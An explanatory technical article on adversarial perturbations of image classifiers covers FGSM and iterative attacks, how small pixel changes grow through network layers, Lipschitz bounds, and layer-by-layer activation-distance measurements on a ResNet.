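# How adversarial perturbations change the activations of image classifiers, layer by layer

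## The classifier, its layers and the gradient-sign attack

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to those values that makes the classifier return a wrong label, even though a person would notice little or nothing. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". They found them with a numerical search for the smallest change that would make the network assign a given picture to a chosen class, such as "ostrich". The search succeeded on every network they tried, but it was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a formula that needs only one gradient calculation.

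The change to the pixels is too faint to see, but by the network's last layer it has grown large enough to make the classifier output the wrong label.

### From pixels to a label

*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) uses a convolutional network small enough to follow by hand. Its input is a 28×28 greyscale picture of a piece of clothing, represented as 784 numbers between 0 and 1. The first layer has 32 filters, each a 3×3 grid of weights set during training. The network places the grid over a patch of the picture, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the nine products. Repeating this at every position gives a 28×28 map of responses, called a channel, so the 32 filters produce 32 channels.

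The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative response with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Max-pooling divides each channel into 2×2 squares and keeps the largest number in each, which halves the height and width. A second convolution applies 64 filters, each covering a 3×3 patch across all 32 channels. After another ReLU and another max-pooling step, 64 channels of 7×7 remain.

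The network puts these 3,136 numbers in one row, h, and a final linear layer turns the row into ten scores, called logits, one per class. The logit of class k is a weighted sum, z_k = w_k·h + b_k, where w_k holds that class's weights and b_k is a constant. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), and the class with the largest logit is the predicted label.

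In this last stage, class t beats the true class y when the difference z_t − z_y = (w_t − w_y)·h + (b_t − b_y) is positive. The weights are fixed, so an attack can only make it positive by moving h along the direction w_t − w_y. Changes to h orthogonal to that direction don't affect the difference.

Deeper networks stack many more convolutions, and *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) made them easier to train with skip connections. A block of two or three layers computes a function F of its input x, then adds the input back, channel by channel: y = F(x) + x. If an attack shifts the block's input by d, the sum shifts by d + F(x + d) − F(x). The original shift carries forward unchanged, and the convolutions add their own contribution. A ReLU follows the addition and may cut off part of the combined shift. These networks, called ResNets, end with global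 average pooling, which replaces each channel with its mean, followed by the linear layer and softmax as before.

Steinberg and Munro (2022), in *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, followed attacked images through an 18-layer ResNet. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 colour pictures in ten classes. At successive points the network holds this many numbers:

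| Point in the network | Channels × height × width | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 × 32 × 32 | 3,072 |
| First convolution, first group of blocks | 64 × 32 × 32 | 65,536 |
| Second group | 128 × 16 × 16 | 32,768 |
| Third group | 256 × 8 × 8 | 16,384 |
| Fourth group | 512 × 4 × 4 | 8,192 |
| After average pooling | 512 | 512 |
| Logits | 10 | 10 |

### Activations as a vector

Each place in a layer that produces a number is a unit, and the number it outputs for a given image is its activation. Listing all of a layer's activations in an arbitrary order that is the same for every image gives a vector, φ(x), which is the layer's representation of the image x. Coordinate 5,000, for example, always belongs to the same filter at the same position. Subtracting one image's vector from another's therefore compares each unit's activation on the two images, which lets us define the distance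 between two images at a layer and the direction from one to the other.

Szegedy and colleagues offered a further reason to work with the whole vector. They collected the images that activated a single unit most strongly, then the images that scored highest along a random direction in the same layer. Both sets looked equally coherent. For example, one row of digits shared round strokes and another shared diagonal strokes. They concluded that meaning lies in the space of activations more than in the individual units. They judged the images by eye, so this is weak evidence about what single units do.

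Treating a layer's activations as a vector also has a drawback. If a response in an early layer shifts by one position, one unit switches off and another switches on, so the Euclidean distance can be large even though the displacement is small.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

During training, a loss measures the network's error on an image. For classifiers this is usually the cross-entropy, J(x, y) = −log p_y, which is small when the network gives the true class y of image x a high probability p_y. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise it.

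Backpropagation, the procedure that computes derivatives from the output back towards the input, gives the gradient g = ∇x J(x, y). It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry tells how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation η the loss is roughly

J(x + η, y) ≈ J(x, y) + Σ_i g_i η_i.

Now limit every η_i to lie between −ε and +ε. This limit ε is the perturbation budget. Since no term in the sum depends on any other, the best choice is to take each one separately and push it to the limit: +ε where g_i is positive, −ε where it is negative. That gives FGSM:

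x' = x + ε·sign(∇x J(x, y)).

To first order, the loss rises by ε times the sum of all |g_i|. With thousands of pixels that sum can be large, which is the core of Goodfellow's linear explanation. For logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, the formula gives exactly the worst perturbation within the budget. For a deep network it is an approximation, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes the method as designed to be fast rather than optimal. In practice, a final step clips x' to keep every pixel within the legal range.

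The sign function discards the size of each entry, so a pixel whose derivative is 0.5 and a pixel whose derivative is 0.0001 both move by the full ε. This is correct when the limit applies to each pixel separately, because changing one pixel less doesn't allow another to change more. If the limit were on the perturbation's overall Euclidean length, the best direction would be the gradient itself, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant, the Fast Gradient Value method, that keeps the raw gradient. The two directions are fairly close: if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve around zero, the cosine of the angle between g and sign(g) is about 0.8. But FGSM alters nearly every pixel, including those that hardly affect the loss, so some of the change it causes in early layers may have little to do with the wrong label.

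Researchers give budgets in different units, which makes papers easy to misread. An 8-bit image stores each value as an integer from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 on that scale is the same budget as ε = 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Steinberg and Munro used 3/255 on CIFAR-10. Durgule's budgets of 0.1 and 0.2 correspond to about 26 and 51 steps out of 255, which is far too large for a colour photograph. Budgets above 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale stop making sense because an attacker can then turn any picture into uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*.

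### Choosing the wrong class, or leaving it open

FGSM as written is untargeted: it pushes the loss for the true class up and leaves open which wrong class wins. The targeted form picks a class t and pushes the loss for t down, so the sign reverses:

x' = x − ε·sign(∇x J(x, t)).

In the untargeted attack, the gradient of the cross-entropy is Σ_k p_k (∇z_k − ∇z_y), summed over every class k except the true class y. Each wrong class contributes a term weighted by its current probability, so the runner-up tends to dominate. The targeted attack instead follows Σ_k p_k (∇z_t − ∇z_k), summed over every class except the target t. On a confidently classified image, nearly all the weight falls on the true class, so the step raises the target's logit and lowers that of the true class.

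This fits the observation in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) that untargeted attacks on ImageNet, a dataset with a thousand classes, can produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. The paper therefore also uses attacks that target the class with the lowest predicted probability, which produce errors such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane. The choice of target class matters for any claim about activations, because moving an image to a similar breed takes a smaller change than moving it to an aeroplane.

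### Many small steps

The same paper introduced the basic iterative method (BIM). It starts from the original image and applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step α, recomputing the gradient each time:

x_{n+1} = Clip{ x_n + α·sign(∇x J(x_n, y)) }.

Clip moves any pixel more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget. With α = 1 on the 0–255 scale, Kurakin and colleagues ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which is ten steps for ε = 8. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, uses the same update but usually starts at a random point within the budget. "Projection" is a more general term for the clipping step.

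Both attacks succeed more often than FGSM at the same ε because the loss surface is curved. With the second-order term included, the approximation above becomes J + g·η + ½ηᵀHη, where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The first-order gain grows in proportion to ε and the curvature term in proportion to ε², so the starting gradient predicts the loss less accurately as the step gets longer. After a perturbation η, the gradient is roughly g + Hη. An iterative attack accounts for this change by recomputing the gradient at every step, while FGSM uses only g. The advantage can become very small when ε is small enough, and Mądry and colleagues report that FGSM then often finds nearly the same images as PGD.

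They also restarted PGD from many random points around the same image. The final losses were close together, but the perturbations were far apart, with angles between them close to 90 degrees. A PGD image is therefore one of many that would have raised the loss about as much, and activations measured on a single run describe only that image.

Adversarial training means attacking the network during training and teaching it to label the attacked images correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the weights that minimise the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can cause for each image, averaged over the training images.

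When networks are trained this way against single-step attacks, their resistance to PGD sometimes falls to almost nothing within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while their accuracy on FGSM images rises sharply. Researchers call this failure catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) shows how curved the loss can be in such a network, trained at ε = 8/255. An FGSM step of 2/255 often fools the network, but a step of 6/255 along the same line mostly does not, because the loss rises and then falls again and the longer step goes past the peak. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) tracks the collapse with gradient alignment, which equals one if the network is linear within the budget and is close to zero if gradients at different points there are nearly perpendicular. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, gradient alignment fell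 from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found that a network trained on FGSM images can classify them better than the unaltered originals. FGSM computes its perturbation from the true label y, and the network learns to recover the label from the perturbation, an effect they named label leaking. Activations measured on such a network could also carry the leaked label. To prevent the leak, they replace y with the network's own prediction when computing the perturbation.

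### What to compare an attacked image with

Kurakin and colleagues call any image the attack produces "adversarial", whether or not it fools the network. Steinberg and Munro measured only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, so averages over the two kinds of set are not interchangeable.

The most direct measurement subtracts the original image's activations at a layer from those of its adversarial version. The difference, φ(x') − φ(x), is the activation shift, which gives the distance and direction the attack moved the image at that layer. The attack causes the whole shift, because nothing else differs between the two runs. The shift's raw length is not very meaningful for comparing layers, since one layer has 65,536 coordinates and another has ten. Steinberg and Munro therefore divide this length by the average distance between different images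 at the same layer to get a normalised distance.

The size of a shift in activations doesn't indicate its direction. To find out whether the perturbed image has come to resemble the class the network now assigns it, one compares its activations with those of target-class samples, which are real images of that class. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the target class beforehand. In an untargeted attack, the class the network predicts for the perturbed image is used instead. For example, if the network classifies a perturbed cat image as "dog", one compares its activations with those of real dog images.

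That substitution makes the comparison partly circular. The reported class has the highest logit by definition, so some resemblance at the very end of the network is guaranteed, and the useful measurement is how early it begins. The original image's distance to the same dog images also matters, because a cat image that was already near them could be counted as a successful imitation even if the perturbation hardly changed its activations.

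The remaining comparison, with random noise of equal size, separates the effect of the attack's direction from the effect of disturbing the pixels at all. Szegedy and colleagues ran this control on small, non-convolutional networks for handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.06 left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%, barely above the roughly 2% on unmodified digits. Perturbations of about that size, computed for the network being tested, raised it to 100%. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that random noise has little effect because zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, including the gradient.

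Random noise can have the same per-pixel limit as an FGSM perturbation but a different Euclidean length. Noise drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε is only about 58% as long. Adding +ε or −ε to each pixel at random matches both the limit and the length. On a 32×32 colour image at ε = 3/255, this noise and the FGSM perturbation both have length 0.65 before clipping.

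## Why a small pixel change grows inside the network: the theory

Random noise and an FGSM perturbation can change every pixel by the same amount but affect the predicted label very differently. The basic reason applies even to a single unit that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results.

### One linear unit

A linear unit outputs w·x + b. A perturbation η changes that output by w·η, the sum of all the products w_i η_i. As with the loss, the largest increase within the budget comes from matching signs, here those of the weights:

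w·(ε·sign(w)) = ε Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁.

If we instead choose each sign by a coin flip, the products mostly cancel, and the typical size of the change (its standard deviation) is ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Suppose the unit takes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image as input, every weight is +0.01 or −0.01, and ε = 3/255. The matched perturbation shifts the output by 3,072 × 0.01 × 3/255, or about 0.36. A perturbation of the same size with random signs typically shifts it by √3,072 × 0.01 × 3/255, or about 0.0065. The ratio is √3,072, or about 55. It is lower when the weights differ in size, falling to about 44 if they follow a bell curve around zero and to 1 if only one weight is nonzero.

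Goodfellow and colleagues built their explanation of adversarial examples on this sum. With n inputs and an average weight size of m, the output can move by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though the limit on the change to each pixel stays fixed. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" because a faint signal that lines up with the weights can outweigh much stronger signals that don't. Logistic regression is a linear unit followed by a squashing function. Their logistic regression model had an error rate of 1.6% when separating handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised it to 99%.

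Random signs are such a poor substitute for the gradient's signs that training on them hardly protects a network against FGSM. On MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits, FGSM at ε = 0.25 fooled a maxout network (one whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) 89.4% of the time. Training with a random ±0.25 added to every pixel lowered that rate only to 86.2%.

In the first layer of a convolutional network, the gain from matched signs is much smaller than 55. A 3×3 filter over three colour channels takes only 27 inputs, so matched signs can change its output by at most √27, or about 5, times as much as random ones. Most units gain less than that because they share pixels with other units. The first convolution in Steinberg and Munro's ResNet computes 65,536 units from the same 3,072 pixel values, and a pattern that suits one filter at one position will be wrong for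 other filters and for overlapping positions. FGSM also chooses its signs to raise the loss, and these may have little to do with the weights of any particular filter. A factor near 55 is possible only for units that depend on most of the image, which are the logits and units deep in the network.

### Through many layers

For a small perturbation, the activation shift at layer k is approximately

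φ_k(x + η) − φ_k(x) ≈ J_k η.

J_k is the layer's Jacobian, a table of derivatives with one row per activation and one column per pixel value. The chain rule builds it up from the layers before it:

J_k = D_k W_k ⋯ D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1.

Here W_i holds the weights of layer i written as one large matrix. For a ReLU layer, D_i is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Max-pooling adds a matrix that keeps one number from each square.

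Each row of J_k corresponds to w in the one-unit calculation. In the first layer, a row has at most 27 non-zero entries. In deeper layers, a row can have non-zero entries across the whole image, so the change in the corresponding activation can combine thousands of small pixel changes.

The same formula puts a limit on what "growth" can mean. Let v_k be the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations of layer k. Backpropagation computes the pixel gradient as g = J_kᵀ v_k, so

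v_k·(J_k η) = g·η = ε‖g‖₁

for an FGSM perturbation, whichever layer k is. (In a ResNet this holds at the output of a block, but not at a convolution that a skip connection bypasses.) To first order, then, the shift at the first layer already accounts for the entire rise in the loss, and later layers only carry it forward. The size of the shift relative to the activations around it can still change a great deal from layer to layer. It rises wherever a layer's weights cancel most of the original signal but add up the perturbation.

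### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an image of four pixels, all equal to 0.5, and a network with two hidden units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄ + 0.2)

h₂ = ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 0.1).

The network outputs class A if the margin h₁ − h₂ is positive and class B if it is negative. The four pixels cancel exactly, so h = (0.2, 0.1) and the margin is 0.1, which gives class A.

Both units are on, so the gradient of the margin is (2, 2, −2, −2). To lower the margin with ε = 0.1, FGSM subtracts 0.1 from the first two pixels and adds 0.1 to the other two. The four changes add up within each unit, lowering the sum inside h₁ by 0.4 and raising the sum inside h₂ by 0.4.

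| | Original | Linear prediction | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| h₂ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Margin | 0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 |

The image vector has length 1 and the perturbation has length 0.2, a relative change of 20%. The hidden vector has length 0.22 and shifts by 0.45, a change of 200%. Changing the pixels by the same amounts with signs (+, −, +, −) leaves both hidden units unchanged.

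Of the 16 possible sign patterns, six leave the margin unchanged, five increase it and five flip the label. With only four pixels, matched signs are √4 = 2 times as effective as typical random ones. Random signs therefore often do nearly as well as the attack, but they almost never do with thousands of pixels.

The attack lowers the activation of the unit that favours A, which accounts for 0.2 of the 0.6 drop in the margin. It also raises the activation of the unit that favours B, which accounts for the other 0.4. The contributions differ because the ReLU stops an activation from falling below zero but doesn't limit how far it can rise.

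The linear prediction is exact until ε = 0.05, where h₁ switches off. Up to that point, the margin falls as 0.1 − 8ε, so the label changes at ε = 0.0125. After it, the margin falls only half as fast and ends at −0.5 instead of the predicted −0.7. The linear approximation correctly predicts the misclassification here but overstates the size of the final margin.

The linear prediction can also underestimate how far the margin falls. If the constant in h₂ is −0.1 instead of 0.1, that unit is off for the original image and contributes nothing to the gradient. The margin starts at 0.2, and the linear prediction after the attack is −0.2. But the attack turns h₂ on and raises its output to 0.3, so the actual margin is −0.3.

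### A ceiling from the layer norms

The Jacobian describes one image and its immediate neighbourhood. To limit the shift for every image and every perturbation, Szegedy and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can stretch the distance between any two inputs. For a layer's weights this factor is the operator norm ‖W‖, the largest singular value of the matrix. A ReLU can't increase a distance, and neither can max-pooling over squares that don't overlap. The factors therefore multiply:

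‖φ_K(x + η) − φ_K(x)‖ ≤ ‖W_K‖ ⋯ ‖W_2‖ ‖W_1‖ ‖η‖.

They calculated the norms for AlexNet, a network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers trained on ImageNet. The last column multiplies them up:

| Layer | Largest stretch | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 27.5 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 193 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 1,444 |
| Convolution 5 | 11 | 15,881 |
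| Fully connected 1 | 3.12 | 49,550 |
| Fully connected 2 | 4 | 198,198 |
| Fully connected 3 | 4 | 792,792 |

No single layer of AlexNet can stretch a perturbation by more than a factor of 11, but the product of the layers' maximum factors is almost 800,000, not counting the normalisation layers. Skip connections don't prevent this growth. If the function F inside a residual block can stretch distances by up to a factor of L, the whole block can stretch them by up to 1 + L. With L = 1, eight blocks can stretch a perturbation by up to 2⁸ = 256.

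An upper bound this large is little help in predicting what an attack will do. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that large bounds don't imply that adversarial examples exist, although small bounds rule them out. Suppose AlexNet's top logit leads by 10 and pixel values run from 0 to 1. The product then guarantees that the label stays the same only for perturbations shorter than about 0.000009. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 3/255 on a 224×224 colour image is far longer, at 4.6.

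Measured stretches are far smaller than the theoretical upper bounds. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) calculated a bound of 2.51 × 10³ for a trained AlexNet, while the largest stretch among the sampled inputs was 7.32 × 10⁻³. For GoogLeNet, a deeper ImageNet network, the bound was 9.67 × 10¹² and the largest measured stretch was 4.84 × 10⁻². Sampling can miss the worst direction, which may explain part of each gap. It probably doesn't explain all of AlexNet's gap, a factor of about 340,000, because random directions fall short of the worst one by a factor of only about 400 for a linear unit with as many inputs as a 224×224 colour image.

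The paper gives two reasons for the rest. First, the direction a layer stretches most may not be among the signals that the previous layer can produce. For example, if one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse, the product of the norms is 100, but the two layers together leave every vector unchanged. Second, ReLUs and max-pooling usually shrink distances. In the four-pixel network, the perturbation lies exactly along the most stretched direction, so the bound on the change in the margin, 0.8, matches the linear prediction. The actual change is 0.6 because h₁ switches off.

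*Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that finding the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Its automatic version of the norm product gives an upper bound of 3.62 × 10⁷ for AlexNet, and a refined method lowers this to about 5.45 × 10⁶. The published upper bounds for AlexNet differ by a factor of more than 10,000, presumably because the calculations used different trained copies, input scales and treatments of the layers.

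A local bound, which covers only perturbations up to a given size around one image, can be much tighter, because a unit that stays off for all of these perturbations contributes no stretch. In the altered four-pixel network, h₂ stays off as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.025, so the hidden layer stretches such perturbations by a factor of at most 2, compared with 2.83 for the full weight matrix. Avant and Morgansen (2021), in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks*, kept track of which activations are zero to obtain local bounds below the global ones for networks as large as AlexNet and VGG-16. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of affine-ReLU functions* (2020) shows that, in networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the local bound rises with the size of the perturbation and approaches the global norm only when the perturbation is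 large.

### Is linearity the cause?

Nobody disputes that matched pixel changes add up, since this is arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues went further and claimed that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear functions. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested nearly the opposite, that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets scattered densely through the space of images, which fits a highly non-linear function.

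Part of the evidence for linearity was that designers choose ReLUs, and keep sigmoid units away from their flat ends, because near-linear functions are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues also plotted the ten logits of a maxout network for one MNIST digit as ε varied. The curves were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over wide ranges of ε. If adversarial examples lay in small pockets, the wrong labels would have appeared only over narrow ranges.

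"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" compared the mistakes of different models on the same attacked handwritten digits. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier were both wrong, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. An RBF network, whose units respond only near a learned centre, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. This fits the idea that the maxout network has a large linear component, but the comparison covers only handwritten digits and perturbations that are easy to see (ε = 0.25).

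In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) disputed the argument from dimension. They noted that the change w·η grows with the number of pixels, but so does the original w·x if the weights and pixel values keep the same distributions, so the ratio stays constant. To test this, they enlarged MNIST digits from 28×28 to 200×200 and trained a linear classifier at each size to separate 3s from 7s. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the digits took perturbations of length 4.6 and 31 respectively, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. Having fifty times as many pixels therefore made the classifier no easier to fool.

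The smallest ε that flips a linear classifier's label is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖₁. On the enlarged digits, the numerator and denominator both grow in proportion to the number of pixels d, because neighbouring pixels are nearly identical and so are their weights. The required ε therefore stays roughly constant. With random weights, the products of weights and pixels partly cancel, so w·x grows only as √d while ‖w‖₁ grows as d, and the required ε shrinks as 1/√d. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves a version of this for many standard architectures before training, showing that with the usual initial weights, the ‖·‖₁ norm of the gradient grows as √d. The objection from dimension therefore holds for weights that follow the data closely, but not for weights unrelated to it. A trained network may lie anywhere between these two cases.

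Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity alone doesn't produce adversarial examples, by constructing two classes of images for which a linear classifier has none. Every image was 100×100 pixels with random noise in the left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and gave equal weight to every pixel in the right half. Moving an image to the decision boundary requires turning the whole right half grey (ε = 0.5), and a person would also call that image a borderline case.

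Tanay and Griffin propose instead that the boundary between the classes lies close to the data because it has tilted in a direction in which the data hardly vary. Suppose one class lies near (1, 0) and the other near (−1, 0), with almost no variation in the second coordinate. A classifier with weights (1, 0) puts its boundary at distance 1 from both. Weights of (1, 10) classify the same data just as well, but the boundary now passes within about 0.1 of each class, so a small change to the second coordinate can move a point across it. They worked this out for linear classifiers and found that stronger regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training, reduced the tilt. In this account, small changes to many pixels still add up to push an image across the boundary, and the tilt explains why a small total is enough for some classifiers.

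Another objection is that the linear approximation may not hold all the way from an image to its adversarial version. A ReLU network is exactly linear only within regions where no unit switches on or off. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) devised an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line between two images crosses from one region to another. They applied it to MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using lines from test images to FGSM versions that the networks misclassified. These lines crossed many region boundaries, so the images and their adversarial versions were not in the same region. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the FGSM line had a median of 1.36 times as many crossings per unit length as a line in a random direction, although the middle half of the ratios ranged from 0.99 to 1.76.

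Crossings may not matter if the gradient stays roughly the same on both sides, so they also compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients further along the line. The average error was above 250%, and they concluded that the assumption behind the linear explanation is false.

It does falsify the strict version, in which the network is a single linear function from the original image to the attacked one. But as Goodfellow and colleagues noted, FGSM can work even if the gradient changes along the way, as long as it keeps a positive dot product with the perturbation. Suppose the gradient of a CIFAR-10 network changes by 2.5 times its own length, in a direction unrelated to the perturbation. The original gradient contributes about 44ε‖g‖₂ to the rise in the loss, while the change typically adds or removes about 2.5ε‖g‖₂, or 6% of that, so the attack can remain almost as effective.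 In real networks the change is sometimes related to the perturbation, which is how a longer FGSM step can fail where a shorter one succeeds after catastrophic overfitting.

Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist attacks, with PGD images or with DiffAI (a method that trains on calculated bounds for the output), had up to five times fewer crossings than ordinary ones, so they were more linear. This is compatible with the "too linear" explanation because steepness makes a network vulnerable, and linearity lets a single gradient calculation find the steep direction. The first-order damage is ε‖g‖₁, which is small for a linear function with a small gradient.

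### A proof for random convolutional networks

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that one small gradient step flips the output of most convolutional networks with random weights. The networks choose between two classes by the sign of a single output. For any fixed input with values between −1 and 1, the step flips that sign with probability at least 0.95 over the choice of weights. The step's Euclidean length stays below a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the image. A typical image's length grows as √N, where N is its number of values, so the relative change needed shrinks as 1/√N, which is essentially the smallest possible.

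The proof follows the linear argument but bounds the error of each approximation. With high probability, the output at the original image is at most some constant a, its gradient there has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C from the image. Following the gradient downhill for that distance therefore lowers the output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. The hardest part is showing that the gradient changes so little. To do this, Daniely and Mehalel proved that the largest singular value of a random convolution stays below a constant however large the image is. The norm product is therefore tight enough to be useful for these networks, although it is uninformative for a trained AlexNet.

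The result depends on these conditions:

- The weights are independent draws from a bell curve with the usual initial scaling, so the network is untrained.
- The number of layers is fixed while the image grows, and the image must be large enough.
- The number of channels can't increase too much from one layer to the next, and every layer, including the input, needs a number of channels at least proportional to the logarithm of the number of positions.
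- The activation function is smooth. This excludes the ReLU, although Daniely and Mehalel conjecture that the result extends to it.

Their step also follows the gradient itself, not its sign, so the theorem doesn't cover FGSM directly.

The theorem's proof assumes that the number of channels at most doubles from one layer to the next, which excludes most image classifiers. The ResNet described earlier, for example, goes from 3 colour channels to 64 in its first convolution.

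An earlier theorem, from *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025), does include ReLUs. Its proof takes an input, applies the same rotation to the list of channel values at every position, and considers the inputs produced by all such rotations. A network with random weights has no preferred rotation, so a substantial share of these inputs should fall on each side of the boundary. In high dimensions, almost every rotation is close to any set that makes up a fixed share of all rotations, so nearly every input has a neighbour with the opposite sign. The proof doesn't provide a way to find that neighbour. The relevant dimension is the number of input channels, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a colour image, which has only three.

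An untrained network has learned nothing, so its label is arbitrary both before and after the attack. The theorems show that a small step can reverse the output of a deep convolutional network even when it has not been trained on any data. Sensitivity alone therefore doesn't require an explanation based on what a network has learned, such as superposition. However, training changes the weights, and neither proof covers how the gradient behaves afterward.

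## How far activations move at each layer: distance measurements

The theorems about random weights don't apply to trained classifiers, so researchers measure their activation shifts directly. They run an original image and its adversarial version through the network and calculate the distance between the two sets of activations at each chosen layer.

The Euclidean distance is the length of the activation shift. The cosine distance between two vectors u and v, 1 − (u·v)/(‖u‖‖v‖), depends only on the angle between them. It is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. An attack that doubled every activation in a layer would therefore produce a cosine distance of 0.

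The normalised distance at a layer is the distance an attack moves an image's activations, divided by the average distance between the activations of two different images. Raw distances mislead because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a layer's activations by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the output unchanged but makes every raw distance at that layer ten times as large. Normalising cancels this factor. Suppose an attack moves an image by 12 at one layer, where two different images lie 60 apart on average, and by 3 at a later layer, where they lie 4 apart. The raw distance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, but the normalised distance rises from 12/60 = 0.2 to 3/4 = 0.75.

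### Three attacks on one ResNet

Steinberg and Munro made this measurement on their 18-layer ResNet. They attacked the 9,267 CIFAR-10 test images that it classified correctly, which were 92.67% of the test set. They recorded activations at ten checkpoints: the input image (1), the first convolution (2), the four groups of blocks (3 to 6), the average pooling (7), the logits (8), the softmax probabilities (9) and the predicted label (10). The last three hold ten numbers each, and the predicted label is written as a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other class. To get the average gap at each checkpoint, they compared all 42,934,011 pairs of original images.

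| Attack | Settings | Success rate | Images measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | ε = 3/255, one step | 83.20% | 7,710 |
| BIM | ε = 3/255, ten steps of 1/255 | 99.71% | 9,240 |
| Carlini-Wagner | shortest perturbation found in up to 1,000 steps | 100% | 9,267 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, searches for the perturbation of smallest Euclidean length that changes the label, with no fixed ε. These perturbations are so small that rounding the pixels to 256 levels would essentially undo them, so Steinberg and Munro rounded the FGSM and BIM images but not the Carlini-Wagner ones.

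The average normalised distance rose with depth under all three attacks, except for a dip at the logits. Its values at the input and at checkpoint 10 follow from simple arithmetic. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so two unrelated images are about √(2 × 3,072) × 0.25, or 20, apart. The FGSM perturbation has length 0.65, so its normalised distance at the input is about 0.03. At checkpoint 10, every successful attack changes the label, which is a distance of √2. About a tenth of image pairs share a label and have distance zero, so the average distance between images is about 0.9√2 and the normalised distance is 1.11. The measurements show where in the network the distance rises from 0.03 to 1.11 in a successful FGSM attack.

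The dip occurs between the pooled activations (checkpoint 7) and the logits (checkpoint 8). Steinberg and Munro note that checkpoint 8 follows a purely linear step, unlike the convolutional checkpoints before it. The dip may occur because this linear layer turns 512 numbers into ten, so at least 502 independent directions in the pooled layer have no effect on any logit. Any part of the attack's shift along those directions disappears, while much of the difference between images should remain because training gives the layer weights that separate the classes.

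The attacks differ most in the last steps. FGSM's distance jumps from the logits to the softmax probabilities. Carlini-Wagner's jumps one step later, from the probabilities to the label, and BIM has the smoothest rise of the three. A two-class example with invented logits reproduces this pattern. Let images of one class have logits (10, 0) and images of the other (0, 10), and divide each shift by the gap between the two classes:

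| Where the attack leaves a (10, 0) image | Logits | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barely over the boundary: (4.9, 5.1) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1 |
| Moderately over: (4, 6) | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Far over: (1, 9) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1 |

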